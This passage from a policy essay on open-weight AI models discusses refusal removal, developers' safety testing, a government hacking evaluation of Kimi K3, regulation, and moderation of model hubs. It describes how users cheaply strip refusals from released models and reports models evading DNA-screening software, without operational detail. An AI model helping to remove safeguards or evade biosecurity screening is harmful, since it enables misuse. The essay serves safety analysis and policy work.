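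The baseline can also be unsafe. Beam's comparison group includes Kimi K3, and Moonshot reports no test of severe misuse in its launch post for that model. Reflection AI gives its "Critical" rating for hacking only when a model makes a decisive contribution that would have been impossible with an existing open model or with a leading model that lacks robust safeguards. Under a standard like that, a careless release makes later releases easier to justify.

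The argument also assumes that society's defences will hold. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports AISI's finding that the gap in hacking ability between open and closed models shrank this year, which leaves defenders less time to prepare. In biology, companies that make DNA to order screen requests for dangerous sequences, and Reflection AI tested whether models could get past screening software. Beam averaged 27.9% and Kimi K3 46.2%. The test covered only ten sequences and nobody ordered any DNA, but it suggests that models' abilities may require stronger screening.

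Kapoor and colleagues' method still applies when the facts change. In 2024 they saw little evidence that open models helped attackers find software flaws, but anyone repeating their analysis today would have to weigh GLM-5.3's working attacks on Firefox.

### Should users be free to remove refusal?

Weidmann's objection to refusals is strongest when the refusal is political. Refusing to write a poem praising Tibetan independence protects nobody from violence, and removing that refusal undoes censorship.

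There are practical reasons too. OpenAI describes the ability to modify open models as one of their most useful properties, and Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model close to the leading ones. Researchers studying how refusal works also need to be able to switch it off.

Common tools remove refusals on every subject at once, so a copy modified to discuss Tibet will also try to answer questions about nerve agents. An attempt to remove only Kimi K2's refusals about hacking partly succeeded, which suggests that people could one day remove some refusals and keep others. But a right to remove refusals selectively would not stop someone who wants to remove all of them.

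Someone can accept Weidmann's argument and still want strict tests before release. If many people have good reasons to remove a model's refusals, the developer should expect them to do so and should assess the model with its refusals removed. The argument also supports leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model rather than training it to refuse, since a model without detailed knowledge of pathogens can still discuss politics, fiction and most medicine freely.

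### What developers have tested

Developers' published documents vary widely. OpenAI tested the released gpt-oss and versions it had fine-tuned to cause harm. Its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that none of them reached "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking.

Reflection AI's account of its biology, chemistry and hacking tests mentions no version of Beam with refusal removed. Some of its methods partly make up for this. On one set of advanced biology questions, Beam refused 4.9% of the time and answered 37.9% correctly, and the company also gives the score without the refusals:

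*37.9 ÷ (100 − 4.9) ≈ 39.8%*

In chemistry, it scores answers by the probability the model gives each answer letter, as Dombrowski and colleagues did, so refusals don't affect the result. Neither method helps with long, openly dangerous requests, where refusals hide the most.

*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes safety tests on a family of six open models with 0.9 to 375 billion weights. Each model answered 88 kinds of safety task in chat, and the family was also tested on 311 agent tasks using browsers, code and files. These tests measure how the models behave, which matters to a business that runs them unmodified, but not what the models could do after someone retrained them.

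Moonshot published less about Kimi K3. Its launch post, Kimi (2026), gives results on dozens of benchmarks for coding, office work and vision. It lists three limitations, including a tendency to make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf, but none concerns misuse. The abstract of the technical report that followed, *Kimi K3* (2026), describes "extensive evaluations" of the model's abilities but mentions no safety test.

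When its R1 paper appeared in *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek reported refusal and jailbreak tests and warned that further fine-tuning could undo the model's built-in protections. Its December 2026 policy of testing without server-side guardrails goes further, but a model tested without those filters can still refuse requests.

Among the other large developers, Google tested Gemma 3 (2025) with multiple-choice questions on biological, radiological, nuclear and chemical hazards. Meta gave volunteers Llama 3 (2024), along with search and coding tools, and compared their plans for fictional attacks with those of people who had only the internet. Alibaba's technical report on Qwen3 (2025) and Mistral's launch post for Mistral 3 (2025) focus on performance and report no tests for severe risks.

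| Developer and model | Severe-risk tests on the released version | Severe-risk tests with refusal removed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, gpt-oss | Yes | Yes |
| Reflection AI, Beam | Yes | None described |
| Google, Gemma 3 | Yes, on knowledge | None described |
| Meta, Llama 3 | Yes, with volunteers | None described |
| DeepSeek, R1 | Refusal and jailbreak tests | None described |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3 | None in the launch post | None in the launch post |
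| Alibaba, Qwen3 | None described | None described |
| Mistral, Mistral 3 | None described | None described |

A company with a blank in this record may have run tests and kept the results private or given them only to a regulator. But anyone else who wants to know how dangerous the model is without its refusals has to find out independently, after the weights are public.

### Kimi K3 before its weights were public

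Two government bodies, AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 for hacking and published their joint results on 23 July (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). That was a week after Moonshot began offering the model through its own service and four days before the deadline it had set for publishing the weights.

ExploitBench has 41 tasks based on real flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. Kimi K3 scored 32% on it, and GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking a month earlier, scored 24%. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The most capable closed models did so on 20 tasks on average.

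The agencies also used the simulated 32-step attack on a company network from AISI's earlier comparison. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28.5. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* points out that later steps take longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so reaching step 17 is less than half the work.

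Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the best closed models managed it six or seven times. One success in ten shows that the model can complete the attack but gives little information about how often, since the true rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. UK AISI / CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. The simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

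Kimi K3's safeguards didn't prevent the hosted version from attempting any of this, so removing refusal would apparently have changed little. The agencies did have to switch off system-level safeguards to measure the American models' full ability.

Testing a hosted model gives a minimum estimate of what it could do once its weights are released. Someone with Kimi K3's weights can probably make it do anything it did through Moonshot's service. They might also improve its hacking ability with further training, although OpenAI gained very little that way with gpt-oss. The agencies could run only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and their overall estimate of its hacking ability is based only on ExploitBench.

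A test of a hosted model is much less informative when the model does refuse. If Kimi K3 had declined a question about pathogens, the evaluators couldn't have told whether the refusal came from the weights or from a filter on Moonshot's servers that isn't part of the download. They also couldn't have learned what the model would have answered if it hadn't refused. The joint evaluation covered only hacking, so it doesn't show how much biological knowledge Kimi K3 could provide if it didn't refuse.

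*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared the hosted model with the official weights run by another company without a filter. The comparison is useful, but the hosted model also had step-by-step reasoning switched on while the other copy had it switched off, so a difference between them could come from either change. Separating the effects would require testing at least one more version, with the filter off and reasoning on. A further version with refusal removed would show what the weights can do at their most compliant.

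Moonshot's gap of up to 11 days between hosting the model and publishing its weights still helped, because outside evaluators could report before the weights were out. Casper and colleagues recommend such staged releases so that developers can watch for unexpected uses and change their plans. But the gap works as a safeguard only if a bad result can stop the release.

### What laws and codes require

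European Union law comes closest to ruling out credit for removable refusals. The EU's AI Act exempts many open models from its paperwork, but not the most capable ones, which it treats as posing systemic risk. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) sets out how developers of those models can comply. Companies that sign it promise safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and the code lists fine-tuning attacks as an example. Signatories must also consider how they will release the model.

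It is hard to call refusal robust in this sense when a user can remove it for a few dollars. Under the code, developers are also supposed to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as realistic misusers could, which for an open-weight model should include removing its refusals. But the code doesn't explicitly require testing a version without refusals, so a developer could argue that some other method is enough. The code is also voluntary. Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed it in 2025, and Meta declined.

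The rules are weaker for people who alter models. Under European Commission guidelines from 2025, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million processor-hours, so the threshold would be roughly:

*2,100,000 ÷ 3 = 700,000 processor-hours*

Hadetskyi and colleagues used about 600 processor-hours to study refusal removal in 24 models. A compute threshold makes sense for changes that add new abilities, but it exempts almost everyone who removes refusals, because removal takes so little compute.

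The United States has no federal law that requires a developer to test a model without refusals before publishing its weights. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised the government to monitor open-weight models without restricting them. An executive order of June 2026 directs agencies to set up a voluntary review before release and a "classified benchmarking process" for advanced hacking ability. That process is meant to measure what a model can do, which is the right test for open weights, but a developer can decline the review.

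California came closer to holding developers responsible for altered copies of their models. Senate Bill 1047 would have required the largest developers to take reasonable care to prevent their models, and many fine-tuned versions of them, from enabling critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Opponents had argued that no developer of an open model could guarantee what other people would do with it.

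The state's later law, Senate Bill 53 (2025), requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report on those assessments when they release a model. It doesn't specify whether refusals should be in place during testing. It does apply a form of marginal risk, because it excludes harm from information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than an AI model. A developer can therefore use a textbook to claim this exclusion, but not a rival's open-weight model.

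The *International AI Safety Report 2026* imposes no duties, but governments can use it as support for giving refusal some credit for preventing misuse by ordinary users and very little for stopping motivated attackers.

### Testing removal before release

A regulator could require developers to try to remove their own model's refusals and publish the results. Casper and colleagues list such tampering tests among the main technical needs for open-weight models. The basic test is cheap to run, and the results would add to the little public evidence about the newest and largest models.

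The main objection is that passing the test could be misleading, because a slightly different attack can defeat the same defence, and a developer who chooses the attack can choose a weak one. Failing the test would often only confirm what everyone expected.

Both problems shrink if the test also measures what the altered model can do. A developer should strip the refusals by whatever method works best, then test the altered model on biology, chemistry and hacking. If it is no more dangerous than an acceptable baseline, it doesn't matter that its refusals were easy to remove. If it is much more dangerous, the developer has a reason to delay, filter the training data or keep the weights private, even if the refusals were hard to remove.

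If a developer published everything, the details could serve as instructions. It could instead publish the refusal rate, the loss of general ability and the overall risk result, and give the method only to an evaluator such as AISI.

### Duties for companies that run models

Companies that sell access to refusal-removed models could be required to check who their customers are, watch for dangerous patterns of use and keep records for a limited time. Many hosting companies already accept these duties for their own models, and the duties would restore some of the protection lost when a developer publishes the weights.

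They would do most good for the largest models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. It stores them in the same compact format as gpt-oss, which takes about 4.25 bits per weight:

*2.8 trillion × 4.25 ÷ 8 ≈ 1.5 trillion bytes*

That is about 1.5 terabytes, and Kimi recommends running the model on at least 64 specialised processors. Few people could run it at home, so most who wanted Kimi K3 without refusals would have to go through a company.

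Customers with something to hide could avoid such rules by using a provider in a country without them or by running a smaller model privately. Logging would also expose the conversations of doctors, journalists and security researchers who chose an uncensored model for good reasons. Applying the rules only above a certain level of capability would limit that intrusion and focus on the models that are hardest to run elsewhere. It would do nothing about an 8-billion-weight model on a laptop, so the decision to publish the weights still matters more than these rules.

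### Moderating model hubs

Hugging Face and similar sites could delete altered models, hide them from search results or ask users to identify themselves before downloading. Three accounts published more than half of the compressed copies that 10a Labs counted, so acting against a few popular uploaders could make altered models noticeably harder to find.

Deleting every abliterated model isn't realistic, because copies survive elsewhere and people can make new ones. It would also take a working tool away from security researchers.

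Hubs could act more narrowly by removing models that uploaders advertise for crime and keeping the most capable altered models out of default search results. This would do little against a determined attacker, but it would help preserve whatever protection refusal gives against misuse by casual users, because that protection depends on those users still finding the developer's original version first.
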